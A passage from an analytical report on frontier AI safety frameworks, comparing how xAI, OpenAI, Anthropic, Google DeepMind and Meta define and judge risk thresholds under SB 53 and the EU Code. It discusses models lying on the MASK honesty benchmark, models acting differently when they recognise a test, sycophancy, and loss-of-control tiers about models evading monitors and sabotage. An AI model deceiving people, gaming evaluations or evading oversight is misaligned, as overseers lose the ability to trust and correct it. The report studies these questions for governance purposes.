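Suppose, with invented figures, that the model lies on 46% of 500 prompts. The square root is about 0.022, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.4 percentage points. The interval runs from about 41.6% to 50.4%, so its upper end is just over the limit. The result leans towards compliance but is inconclusive, because a model that truly lies half the time could have produced it. If the model lies on 55% of the prompts, the interval runs from about 51% to 59%, entirely above the limit, and the tester has shown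 a breach under the conditions of the test.

The same 46% on 1,000 prompts gives a narrower interval, about 43% to 49%, which would support xAI. If Grok 4 Fast's 47% came from 500 prompts, its interval would be about 43% to 51%, so the model would not have clearly passed even in the favourable setting. With the same number of prompts, Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9% would have an interval of about 68% to 76%, so chance would not plausibly explain its score being above the threshold.

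The formula treats the prompts as a random sample of a larger pool. If the limit is defined as the score on the public set, a tester who runs every question in that set has no such sampling error. The score can still vary between runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Running the whole set several times and reporting the spread would account for this variation.

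An interval says nothing about differences between the tester's run and the company's, and there are several that xAI could point to:

- **The version.** xAI tested the final release of Grok Code Fast 1 for honesty, so an early outside run should match it. A company can later update a model without changing its name.
- **The system prompt and settings.** xAI adds a fixed safety reminder to Grok Code Fast 1 in all its evaluations and deployments, and a tester who reaches the model by another route might miss it. For Grok 4 Fast, reasoning alone moved the rate by 16 points.
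- **The grader.** Somebody, usually another language model, must decide whether an answer contradicts a belief. A grader that excuses role-play will find fewer lies than one that does not.
- **The questions.** An outsider has the public MASK, while xAI used a modified version for Grok 4.20 and a derived one afterwards.

These differences matter most near the limit. A grader slightly stricter than xAI's could account for a result of 55%, but hardly for one of 72%. Companies also make mistakes in their own runs. xAI corrected Grok 4.6's MASK result, among others, five days after publishing the card. If a tester publishes the questions, answers and grading instructions, both sides can argue about particular answers instead of totals.

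xAI's limit refers to the rate at which a model lies on MASK, so a tester who adds harsher pressure to make the model lie more is running a different test, and the result is not better evidence that the model breached the limit. Tests of ability differ because the usual advice is to draw out the most a model can do. The distinction has had no practical effect for xAI since 30 June 2026, because a Grok model that lied on 80% of MASK would not breach any number in its current framework.

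### Whether the score tracks the risk

xAI picked MASK because it regards deception as one of the tendencies that may raise the risk of losing control of a model. Critics doubt the connection. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by the blog AI Lab Watch, holds that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", where misalignment means that a model has aims its developers did not intend.

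The objection is reasonable because a model with no hidden aims can lie on MASK simply by following its instructions. A model that did conceal aims of its own, as people fear in a loss-of-control scenario, would have good reason to answer honestly in anything that looked like a test. xAI concedes part of this in its 2025 frameworks, noting that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a testing environment. When xAI audited Grok 4.20 for harmful tendencies, the model voiced awareness of being tested at a rate of 9%, and xAI cautioned that the true rate might be higher because the model could be aware without saying so.

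xAI's own explanations of its scores point the same way. When Grok Code Fast 1 came out at 71.9%, the company suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent. When Grok 4.20 came in at 27%, xAI put the improvement down to better instruction-following. If both are right, the rate moves with how a model handles instructions at least as much as with any disposition to deceive. And the release of Grok Code Fast 1 suggests that xAI didn't treat the number as a measure of loss of control. It excused the result because the model was for agentic coding, that is, for editing files and running commands with some independence, which is a setting where an uncontrolled model could do more damage than in a chat window.

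The 50% limit is also hard to defend. A model can lie on almost half the questions and still pass. The figure first appears in the February 2025 draft, as an example beside an "X%". xAI does not explain in either later version why the limit is 50% and not 20%, or connect it to any estimate of harm.

Even so, a weak numeric threshold lets outsiders see when a company misses it. Finding that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed its threshold took no expertise, only a comparison of two public documents. Had the framework said that xAI would not deploy models with "an unacceptable tendency to deceive", the company could have released the same model on the same evidence and declared the standard met. Because there was a number, readers can recognise the model card's argument about coding models as a reason for departing from a rule, and judge it as one. This shows that outsiders can hold a company to its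 word, but it doesn't show that the threshold protects anyone, and repeated comfortable passes on an irrelevant test could give people false reassurance.

A precise threshold also exposes a developer to more legal risk than a vague one. Since January 2026, SB 53 has imposed civil penalties on developers that break their own frameworks, and a missed number is much easier to prove than a mistaken judgement. This gives any developer a reason to prefer vague thresholds, though xAI has not said that this is why it removed its limits.

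### Training to the test and tests that wear out

When a developer publishes the test, its own staff know what to improve. xAI writes that it penalises deception during Grok 4.20's training, partly through environments designed to provoke it. That is a reasonable way to make a model more honest, and nothing in the card shows that xAI trained on MASK questions. But the more closely such environments resemble MASK, the more the score can improve without the model becoming more honest elsewhere.

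Two tests of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, gave very different results for xAI's models. On a published evaluation from Anthropic, the rate at which the model changed its answer to suit the user fell from 7% for Grok 4 to 4% for the single-agent Grok 4.20. On xAI's internal test, which compares replies to users with opposite opinions, the rate hardly moved, from 36% to 35%. The tests may measure different things, so the gap isn't evidence that the model was trained to the public test, but a limit on either score alone would be misleading. An outsider can check for such training by writing new questions on the MASK pattern and running them beside the public ones. If a model is much more honest on the public questions, it has probably learned them.

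Tests of ability also stop distinguishing between models once scores level off, and WMDP-Bio had reached that point by 2026. Grok 4.20 scored 91% on it in April, Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% in July and Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% in August. Their scores on VCT, a harder test of biological skill, rose from 54% to 65.5% to 67.4%. xAI did not describe identical test conditions in each card, so small differences mean little, but a threshold based on WMDP-Bio would not have reflected the gains on VCT.

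Some of the sample limits in xAI's February 2025 draft were already out of date when xAI wrote them. The draft gave a limit of 65% on WMDP-Bio and noted that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had already scored 82.2%. The limit could only make sense for a model with its safeguards on, which would refuse many of the questions, but the draft is not clear about whether the limit assumes safeguards.

Tests that have gone stale should be replaced, and a framework can allow for this. Both 2025 versions of xAI's framework reserved the right to revise its list of benchmarks. But xAI did not run the old and new tests on the same model, which would have let readers see what a limit on the old test corresponds to on the new one. Grok 4.5 was the obvious model to use for this comparison.

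## Thresholds stated as descriptions

Most large developers state their thresholds in words, and their own staff decide whether a model meets them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released on 28 May, is a useful example because it is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

### OpenAI's "measurable" tiers

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and loss of control. No tier contains a score or names a test, although OpenAI describes the cyber and CBRN tiers in quantitative terms. It writes that the cyber tiers seek to "quantify model capabilities", incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", and are "measurable thresholds", which closely follows the wording of Measure 4.1 of the Code. OpenAI also writes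 that the CBRN tiers quantify capabilities against "uplift metrics".

Before OpenAI deploys a model, it tests the model and compares the scores with performance levels that it has "pre-determined to indicate" a possible crossing of a threshold. The framework doesn't list those levels. The tiers are therefore mixed thresholds, and the document that SB 53 makes binding contains only the descriptive part.

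A model reaches CBRN Tier 2 when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done otherwise. Of the six questions, OpenAI answers those about ability and baseline fairly well. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

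A fixed 2021 baseline counts all the help that models have added since then. If the baseline were "publicly available tools", every new chatbot would raise it, and a long series of models could each add a little help without any one of them adding a meaningful amount. But an outsider testing a model against the 2021 baseline has to reconstruct what was available that year. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a control group would need a version of the internet without those answers.

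OpenAI's tier doesn't answer the other four questions. It names no test, gives no value for "meaningful", sets no test conditions, and leaves the decision to a holistic judgement of the evidence. The word "enables" is also a problem, because a university trial with a harmless laboratory task covers only one stage of making a weapon. OpenAI could accept that the model raised novices' success rate at that stage and still maintain that the novices could not have made the weapon.

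OpenAI's examples for each tier don't settle such cases. Tier 1 is for models that offer "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, or that give experts minor help. Its examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures. The Tier 2 examples include "accurate and successful troubleshooting". An outsider with a transcript of the model fixing a failed experiment would have to argue about whether the failure was common. No tier clearly covers a model that greatly helps trained biologists make a known weapon, since Tier 2 concerns novices and Tier 3 concerns novel threats or full automation. In practice, such a model would probably help novices too.

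Despite their heading, Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons is classified, the materials are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to give nuclear risk less priority, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and the framework has no threshold for them.

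A model reaches cyber Tier 3 if it can do either of two things. The first is to develop working "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

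OpenAI describes the ability here in more detail than in the CBRN tier, and it gives one test condition, that the model has tools. But it gives no test, value, baseline or decision rule, and a sceptic could use each qualifying word to ask for more evidence. Suppose a security firm shows that a released model, working alone, found and exploited an unknown flaw of the highest severity in each of three widely used operating systems. It is unclear whether three is "many", and whether an operating system is a critical system in itself or only when it runs something like a hospital or a power grid. Read literally, "all severity levels" would also require the firm to find some minor flaws, which is an odd way to establish danger. The phrase more naturally means that the model isn't limited to easy or trivial flaws, but the text allows both readings, and disputes in 2026 were partly about wording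 like this. The firm might have a stronger case under the other route, which doesn't contain the word "many".

Tier 2 of OpenAI's cyber scale is for models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to larger operations, such as by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources, and material technical help with known attack methods. The Tier 1 examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". Most security teams would consider such campaigns serious, so a newcomer going by the examples alone might put them in a higher tier.

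### Manipulation and loss of control

OpenAI's published framework has a heading for harmful manipulation but no tier. OpenAI writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research" and argues that monitoring after release suits the risk better than testing before it. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set tiers for manipulation, so the full framework that the AI Office receives may include one, but the public can't tell.

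OpenAI defines three tiers for loss of control, each combining a level of skill at long tasks with a level of skill at deception. A Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of experts, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model is roughly equal to a human expert and can reliably avoid detection. A Tier 3 model is better than the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it has escaped human control. OpenAI doesn't explain which tier would apply to a model with expert skill at long tasks but no skill at deception.

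OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for "risks related to AI self-improvement". But no tier mentions self-improvement, so it is hard to tell which parts of them are not exploratory.

Tier 2 is also hard to test, because a model that can avoid detection "across a variety of evaluation methods" will show nothing wrong to testers who use those methods. Testers can instead instruct the model to misbehave secretly and count how often their monitors catch it, but this works only if the model tries its hardest. OpenAI doesn't specify a catch rate or list the methods.

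### Four developers compared

Other developers' thresholds work similarly but differ in what they leave undefined. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, below some of them, "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company starts with catastrophic outcomes and assesses how much a model would contribute to them.

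Anthropic has two documents, its Frontier Compliance Framework and an older, better-known voluntary policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It announced the compliance framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The compliance framework has a tiered system for cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage or loss of control. Anthropic's later summary of its commitments also lists harmful manipulation.

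The table compares thresholds by risk. Anthropic's rows come from version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, so they omit the tiers in its compliance framework, including those for cyber offence. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework also set capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes threshold wording from the industry's policies.

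| Risk | Developer and level | Threshold | Baseline | Any number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | OpenAI, Tier 2 | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| Biological and chemical | OpenAI, Tier 3 | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a regulated or novel biological threat with no human help | None stated | None |
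| Biological and chemical | Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to get and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated | None |
| Biological and chemical | Anthropic, novel weapons | Can "significantly help threat actors" to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | None stated | None |
| CBRN | Google, tracked level | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that creates a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | No generative AI | None |
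| CBRN | Google, critical level | Gives the same actors uplift resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI | None |
| Biological and chemical | Meta, high | Could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, such as small groups with little skill mastering complex laboratory work | No general-purpose AI | None |
| Cyber offence | OpenAI, Tier 2 | Gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks | None stated | None |
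| Cyber offence | OpenAI, Tier 3 | Develops zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | None stated | None |
| Cyber offence | Google, critical level | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | None |
| Cyber offence | Meta, high | Could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, such as automated exploitation of flaws in popular software | Cost and time without frontier AI | Flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find; benchmark results for some risks |
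| Loss of control | OpenAI, Tier 2 | "Broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long tasks, and reliably avoids detection | Human experts | None |
| Loss of control | OpenAI, Tier 3 | "Superior to the most expert humans" on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out escape from control | The best human experts | None |
| Loss of control | Anthropic, sabotage | Has enough trust, access and capacity for subterfuge that its sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | None stated | None |
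| Loss of control | Google, tracked level | Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | None stated | None |
| Loss of control | Meta, high | Could "substantially contribute" to Meta losing the ability to evaluate models before release or monitor them in use | None stated | None |
| AI research | Anthropic | Can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | Two years of progress in one |
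| AI research | Google, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially | Historical rates | None |
| AI research | Google, automation | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | Cost of the human team | None |
| Manipulation | OpenAI | No tier | None | None |
| Manipulation | Google, exploratory | Can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, causing additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | None |

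Google defines its misuse thresholds partly by harm, so an outsider trying to show that a model had reached the cyber level would need to estimate how much expected harm the model adds. That depends on the number of attackers and the quality of defences as well as on the model. Google DeepMind publishes neither the "reference scenarios" in which it assesses CBRN uplift nor a figure for "severe". Its two CBRN levels differ only in the adjectives "significant" and "severe". A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, objects to this in a blog post, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and calls the definition of the tracked level for loss of control "notably vague".

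The one merit of that tracked level is that it applies when Google can't rule out the danger, so weak evidence of safety should be enough to trigger it. Google's acceleration level for AI research, by contrast, applies only after people have used the model to speed up progress. Google may use data on its own research progress to decide whether a model has reached that level, and outsiders have no access to those data.

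Meta takes a different approach. The December 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute credited the company's earlier framework with the only outcome-based thresholds among the developers it covered, but also judged that Meta's trigger for mitigation was too high. In the current version, Meta works through these steps:

1. It names a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill.
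2. It works out threat scenarios that could lead to the outcome.
3. It identifies the abilities that a model would need for each scenario.
4. It tests whether the model "could substantially contribute" to any scenario before safeguards are in place. If so, the model is at least at the high threshold, and Meta may deploy it only with validated mitigations.

One of Meta's cyber scenarios comes closest to what an outsider could use. It describes a model that automatically finds and exploits flaws in widely used programs, where the flaws would take a team of human experts at least a month on average to find. An outsider could collect flaws the model found and ask experienced testers how long each would have taken them. The estimates would be rough, since nobody may have been looking for a flaw that went unnoticed for ten years, but they would still be evidence on whether the one-month figure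 was met. The scenario also requires that the flaws lead to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", for which Meta gives no figures.

Meta's critical threshold is harder to assess from outside. A model reaches it if continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Two models with the same abilities could therefore be assigned different levels because Meta plans to release them differently. Meta does say that its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the threshold.

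The sabotage threshold in Anthropic's policy covers how the company uses a model as well as what the model can do. Under this threshold, a model becomes more dangerous when the company gives it more access, and outsiders can't observe that change without help from inside the company.

Numbers can also be ambiguous, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. Version 3.0 of the policy refers to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains that some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. The second is probably harder, since progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't double when researchers work twice as fast. Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect.

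### Required frameworks and voluntary policies

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, so it matters which document the developer has designated as that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary document separate from the required one. Anthropic writes that its compliance framework serves for SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The two documents also define catastrophic risk differently, with the Responsible Scaling Policy using the term in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats, and the compliance framework using SB 53's figures.

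Anthropic's voluntary policy contains several of the promises that would help outsiders most. The company commits to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that explains its reasoning about the dangers of its models. It aims to have credible, independent reviewers assess those reports. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened this arrangement by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Missing a Risk Report would break Anthropic's commitment but probably wouldn't violate SB 53, unless the compliance framework contains the same promise. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might still apply if the company misdescribed what it had done.

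The separation mattered within ten weeks, when Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026. In December 2025 the company had praised SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Earlier versions of the policy had committed Anthropic to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, Anthropic distinguishes its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company made the change openly and gave its reasons, but SB 53 would have had little bearing on it even if it hadn't.

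OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and writes that the framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The best example is its number for AI self-improvement, which has no equivalent in the required framework. OpenAI's most checkable threshold is therefore in the document with the weaker legal standing. The required framework is stricter on the scale of harm, since it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the scale of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

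OpenAI's two documents are not clearly separate, though. In the required one, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment, and writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". California could perhaps argue that OpenAI has incorporated parts of the voluntary document into the binding one. OpenAI would reply that it has named one document as its framework under SB 53.

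Google and Meta appear to keep everything in one document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tentatively welcomes this because the centre's researchers don't consider separate compliance frameworks necessary. With a single document, outsiders don't have to work out which promises are enforceable, but every precise promise carries legal risk.

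Meta didn't sign the EU Code, so of the two regimes only SB 53 would require it to publish a framework. The framework's text overlaps with the statute in places, such as Meta's promise to give authorities summaries of its assessments of risk from using models in-house, "as appropriate". Another promise has become softer. Version 1.1 said that Meta "will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The same passage in version 2 drops those words and says that development may continue "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". An outsider could have asked whether Meta had stopped development under the old wording, but the new wording depends on whether Meta finds the risk acceptable. A strict reader might still find the two versions equivalent, since a risk that nobody can mitigate is not acceptable.

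### Why developers prefer words

Developers' most common reason for describing thresholds in words is that the science is young. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science" and keeps no fixed set of tests for that reason. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, likewise describes setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risk as challenging.

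Independent evidence partly supports them. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best result any company achieved on each criterion. It would get 75% for risk governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas they measured. One interpretation they offer is that governance can borrow from older industries, while AI risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing.

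Anthropic has also promised more precision than it could deliver. Its first policy, from 2023, required it to evaluate models every three months, specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, and set a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in a model. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced the placeholder tasks with ones it considered better. It also reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months. None of these lapses looks dangerous, and replacing the tasks was probably an improvement. But a threshold tied to a poor test can force a company either to break its rule or to keep using the test.

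Secrecy is another reason. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios, and the abilities each one requires, while it works out how to balance transparency and security. This concern is serious in biology, where a list of the steps at which a model must help would also show which steps are hardest for an attacker.

Meta adds that catastrophic outcomes change more slowly than the abilities of any particular model, so a framework built on outcomes should last longer. Descriptions arguably also help outsiders, because any kind of evidence can bear on a description, whereas only results on the named test can bear on a score threshold. For example, a released model's part in a real attack on a hardened network would be direct evidence about OpenAI's cyber Tier 3, but not about whether the model meets a threshold of 12 tasks on a benchmark.

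### The developer as sole judge

The objection to descriptive thresholds is that only the company that wrote them can say when a model has crossed them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, argues that when companies write the rules and then judge their own performance, they fail in predictable ways, even if nobody is negligent. The article quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky offered this as a reason to abandon binding commitments, but it is also a reason to define thresholds tightly, because such pressure has the most effect where the wording is loose.

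SB 53 only partly solves the problem. When Meta published its first framework in 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised its "ambiguous and narrow thresholds" and pointed out that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its promises. California now requires this. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A whistleblower can more easily show that a company ignored a score of 14 than that it wrongly decided a model's help was not "meaningful", because the second is a matter of judgment.

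When a developer rewords a descriptive threshold, readers also may not be able to tell how far it moved, as they could if a score had gone from 60% to 70%. In 2025, Anthropic set a threshold at models that could significantly assist people with basic scientific training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". Version 3.0 of the policy refers to helping such people "create/obtain and deploy chemical and/or biological weapons" with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The new threshold seems narrower in three ways. It drops radiological and nuclear weapons, which the compliance framework still covers. It appears to require help with deploying a weapon as well as getting one, whereas help with any one stage used to be enough. And it applies only to weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic changed the wording again in May 2026, when version 3.3 revised the threshold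 for novel weapons.

Descriptive thresholds are also hardest to apply when a model is close to them, which is when they matter most. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It added that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company didn't rely on that judgement alone, and also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

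The developers' reasons are sound, but the frameworks are vaguer than those reasons justify. The immaturity of testing explains why OpenAI doesn't tie cyber Tier 3 to one benchmark, but not why it leaves "many" undefined. OpenAI could write "at least five" and name the kinds of system it has in mind without inventing a test. Secrecy is a reason to hide a biology test's questions and perhaps its subject, but defining "meaningful" as ten extra percentage points of success would teach an attacker nothing. Wanting flexibility about tests doesn't justify vagueness about who decides.

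Figures from Stelling and colleagues support this last point. The median company scored 20% on risk governance but would score 75% if it copied the best existing practice. This gap was wider than in any other area, and companies could close much of it without advances in evaluation science.

Anthropic concedes much of the objection. It writes that one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and that third parties should ideally judge whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate, through regulation or, in the shorter term, through auditors and standards bodies. For the thresholds in the table, the company that built the model still makes that judgment.

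## How test results become a judgment that a threshold is crossed

A threshold written in words has no effect until someone decides that a model meets it. Developers usually start by working out how a model could contribute to a disaster. They then choose tests of the abilities involved, compare the scores with levels they set beforehand, and ask experts to look into doubtful cases before deciding. The public often learns only the decision and has to infer the evidence behind it.

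### From threat model to decision

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and at which points an AI model would help. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, required the company to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats and had left no substantial threat untested.

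The threat model determines which tests are worth running. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, according to biosecurity experts, making the weapons the company worries about takes a lot of knowledge and skill, attempts often fail, and there are frequently one or more bottleneck steps. An AI model would therefore add risk mostly by guiding someone through a long process over many conversations, not by supplying a single fact such as a chemical formula. A quiz on facts would measure that ability poorly, so a test of troubleshooting would be better.

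Developers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use indicator evaluations, tests whose scores stand in for the capability named in the threshold. OpenAI calls them proxies. Under section 2.3 of its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI compares the scores with levels it has set in advance but not published. It then weighs evidence that takes more time and money to gather, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, consultations with specialists, and third-party evaluations. Its finding "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test methods were. A high score therefore leads OpenAI to look further but doesn't commit it to finding that the threshold is crossed, and OpenAI may discount a score if it doubts the test.

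In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in its policy. It said that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Under version 2.2, it had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. The argument had to cover the threat models, the test results, the effort put into elicitation, and a forecast of how much scores would rise from further training and better techniques before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument was good enough.

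In version 3.0, Anthropic keeps the same two people as the decision-makers. Its experts draft a Risk Report, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

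### Why a low score settles more than a high one

OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that "passing them does not establish" that it has. "Passing" here means scoring high, which isn't enough because indicator evaluations usually test abilities that are necessary for the danger but not sufficient. For example, guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure usually requires being able to answer written questions about it, but someone who can answer them may still be a poor guide.

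Suppose, with invented figures, that testers see a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability would score above the preset level 95% of the time. A model without it would do so half the time, because the questions cover only part of what the ability requires. The chance that the model is dangerous after a low score is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2%

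The same calculation gives about 32% after a high score. A high score makes the danger only somewhat more likely, whereas a low score is nearly conclusive.

This depends on strong elicitation. If the testers make little effort, a dangerous model might score high only 60% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time. A low score would then leave a 12.5% chance that the model is dangerous, about five times the chance in the earlier example. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore required tests on models without safety mechanisms such as training to refuse harmful requests, and with at least basic further training to follow instructions and use tools. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated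 the model was low. OpenAI treats the abilities it elicits in one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

Anthropic's "autonomy checkpoint" was an indicator evaluation designed to rule thresholds out. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both of its AI research thresholds ruled out, since a model that can't finish a day's programming can't replace a researcher. Once models could do such tasks, the checkpoint could no longer show whether they had reached the thresholds, and Anthropic had to start testing for the thresholds themselves.

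Every indicator evaluation of this kind stops being useful as models improve. The tests that could establish a crossing are slower and harder to run, so a company may be unable to rule out or demonstrate a crossing for a long time. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote to version 2.2, and its policy then was to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

### What a precautionary declaration tells an outsider

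In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards without having determined that the model needed them, the first time it had released a model on this basis. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

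Test scores were only part of the reason Anthropic announced stronger protections. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to give its next most advanced model those protections even if it had not yet established that they were needed. It wanted to be ready before they were required, and to start improving them.

OpenAI made a similar declaration in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer terminal and draw on a user's outside data sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the product's system card, states that the company does not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, its definition of High capability in biology and chemistry under the voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treated the system as High anyway and activated the safeguards. A month later, it used almost the same words about the reasoning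 version of its next main model in OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the classification of ChatGPT agent as an example of the precautionary approach that emerging technologies require. This is fair, because waiting for proof would mean releasing a possibly dangerous model without protection while researchers collected the evidence. But once the safeguards are on, OpenAI has less reason to run an expensive trial to determine whether the model helps novices.

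An outsider can infer that the company could not, or chose not to, defend a claim that the model was below the threshold. This is useful to anyone mainly concerned with whether the safeguards are in place, since nobody needs to prove that the model is dangerous. According to the LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, this was the first time that OpenAI's case for safety rested on its safeguards and not just on the model's lack of ability. From then on, evidence that users could get around the safeguards mattered more than another biology score.

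The declaration doesn't show that the model gives novices meaningful help, or even that it is much more capable than its predecessors. According to the same post, ChatGPT agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. A declaration also doesn't show that one company's model is more dangerous than another's, because a more cautious company will declare earlier.

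Precautionary declarations also make later crossings harder to see. If OpenAI treats each new model as High because it can't rule that level out, a later model may actually reach it without any change in the system card's wording.

A missing declaration can be more informative. If a company's rule is to declare a crossing whenever it can't rule one out, its silence implies that it has ruled one out. Outsiders can ask for the low scores and elicitation details that would support this. If the published scores are high, the company must be relying on something else, and outsiders can ask what it is.

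### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds in 2026

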